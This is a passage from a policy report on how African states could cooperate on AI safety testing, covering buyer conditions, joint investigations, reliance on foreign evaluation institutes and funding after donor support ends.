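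Benefits reserved for members attract states only if they are worth having. Many of the most valuable test results belong to developers and a few rich governments, so an African group would at first have little to withhold besides its own language tests. The medicines treaty is weak evidence that reserved benefits attract members, because most of its members joined before the agency offered any services. A report that explains how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for attackers, so foreign institutes will not share such reports with a group that cannot keep them secret.

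### Common market conditions and joint investigations

A country can stop an unapproved medicine at the port or the pharmacy. For hosted AI, the nearest equivalent is control over regulated buyers such as ministries, banks, hospitals and telephone companies. States could agree that these organizations may use a general-purpose model only if its supplier provides a summary of safety tests, a contact for incidents and notice of each new version. The summary could draw on the outside audits that several American companies agreed to in 2026. Kenya's AI Bill, which was still before parliament, contains testing requirements for AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 No 4* (2026). If enacted, the bill could give such a condition legal force in Kenya.

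Two established proposals would check companies across borders without a common regulator. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) would let governments license private regulators, and a company would choose one licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Each government would set its own required outcomes, so the United States and China would not have to agree on them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends that accredited outside bodies certify both a company's management systems and its product. Either approach could save a small state much work. But a government still needs some expertise to tell a careful private regulator from a lax one, and a certificate for good management does not show whether a model helps hackers.

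Small markets have little leverage over a frontier developer, and blocking a useful service may hurt the country more than the company. Making the condition cheap to meet works better than a threat. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a developer earns $200,000 a year in each of ten countries and that meeting any one country's separate rules costs $500,000. It would leave all ten. If the countries adopt one condition that costs $600,000 to meet everywhere, the developer earns $2 million and stays. In general it stays when

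*n* × *m* > *K*

where *n* is the number of countries with the condition, *m* is what the developer earns in each and *K* is the cost of meeting the condition. With these figures, four countries would be enough. Joint medicines reviews work in a similar way when they make Namibia worth supplying alongside Tanzania.

The arrangement weakens if one government drops the condition in return for an investment or cheap cloud services. Segun and colleagues want their African Union forum to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of member states. This would make such side deals more visible, but the forum could not forbid them.

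Joint investigations depend on regulators that already have legal powers. When a company harms people in several countries, the authority with the best access to its staff or records would lead, the others would send complaints and evidence, and each would apply its own law. Fines alone would not deter a large developer, since ten penalties at Kenya's maximum of roughly $40,000 would total $400,000. Orders to delete data or stop a service matter more, and several countries could issue them at the same time.

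Governments cannot enforce most of these conditions once a model's weights are published, though they can still impose rules on local hosting companies and regulated buyers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also recommends releasing open models in phases and keeping records of their later use and redistribution, but developers would have to cooperate before publication. None of the five designs stops a criminal group that runs its own copy of a model, but shared tests can show what such a group could do with it, and early warnings can help hospitals and banks defend themselves.

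### If developers' home states stay out

The United States may be an unreliable partner. It did not take part in the July 2025 testing exercise, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that it withdrew from joint testing commitments. However, an American body helped found the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* still lists the United States among the network's ten members. China, home of Moonshot and other leading developers of open models, is not a member.

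American agencies test AI models at home. The Eastleigh Voice's *Why Kenyans should care as the US tests AI tools* reports that the US government asked Google, Microsoft and xAI for access to unreleased models, and that experts expected indirect effects on AI use in Kenya. Kenyan users benefit if a test leads a company to fix a flaw, though they don't see the results. If the company releases the model without fixing the flaw, they may never learn about it.

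African states can still test released models, report incidents to one another and set conditions for buyers without American or Chinese help. But they would not have access to models before release, which none of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied had. In the worked example, early access adds four weeks to the useful life of a decision, so its absence is a minor problem for a hosted model but a serious one for a dangerous model with published weights.

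The European Union is a more promising partner because its AI Office gained full powers over developers in August 2026. African states could ask it for summaries of its findings in return for language tests. They could also deal with developers directly. Ireri and colleagues recommend that developers work with African research institutions on tests that reflect local conditions, which would improve the companies' safety claims.

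### Dependence on a few evaluators

A state that relies on a reference institute also depends on that institute's access to models, which can change for political or commercial reasons. The UK's institute is an obvious choice as a reference. In September 2026, however, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had not given the institute the model before release, although American organizations got access. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. A state that depended on British reports would have had none for Mythos 5.1 on the day of release.

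The American shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier in the year shows a similar danger for the services themselves. The order came without notice or a date for restoring access, according to the Atlantic Council, and foreign institutions had no way to appeal before the government lifted it on 1 July. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* describes an earlier American rule, since withdrawn, that restricted exports of the most advanced model weights. The rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African.

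Iluobe and Selvan warn of "governance dependency", in which rules written elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities. Relying on a foreign institute's tests could deepen this dependency, because the institute chooses them to suit its own government. An African finance ministry may care most about mobile money fraud, which a British or American institute has less reason to study.

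States can reduce the danger by accepting reports from institutes in at least two jurisdictions, such as Singapore and the European Union, and by agreeing on temporary limits for models that no institute has tested. They can also keep a small team of their own to repeat a sample of the foreign tests, since a state that has never run a test is unlikely to notice a bad one. According to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, Eswatini has opened a standards centre partly to reduce dependence on outside assessments. These measures would not make African states independent, because every institute depends on developers for early access, but they would be better than the usual alternative today, which is to rely on the developer's own claims.

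### Paying for it after donors leave

All twelve projects in Adan and colleagues' study ran on grants, free computing credits or other temporary support. None had all three of the following: its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's institute has a team and a mandate, but the public record does not show that it has dedicated computers.

Free credits also create a conflict of interest. Uhura, a set of tests by the African research community Masakhane, evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic partly with free credits from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this changed the results, but a team that will need more credits has a reason to be lenient toward the company that supplies them.

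The joint scheme for animal medicines in southern Africa stalled when it had no money for a coordinator. Members of an AI scheme should therefore pay for the coordinator and the shared computers themselves, and use donor money for things the programme can continue without, such as travel or extra languages.

Each party to the medicines treaty owes a one-time payment of $100,000. If ten states each paid that amount every year, they would have $1 million a year, a tenth of the average budget that *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* gives for an AI safety institute. They could buy a second-hand cluster and pay a few staff, but they could not test every new model for every danger. They would have to concentrate on work that richer institutes are unlikely to do, mainly tests for fraud and hacking in African languages.

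Contributions may also arrive late, as ECOWAS has found with its import levy. A government that cannot pay on time could lend an evaluator whose salary is already in its budget.
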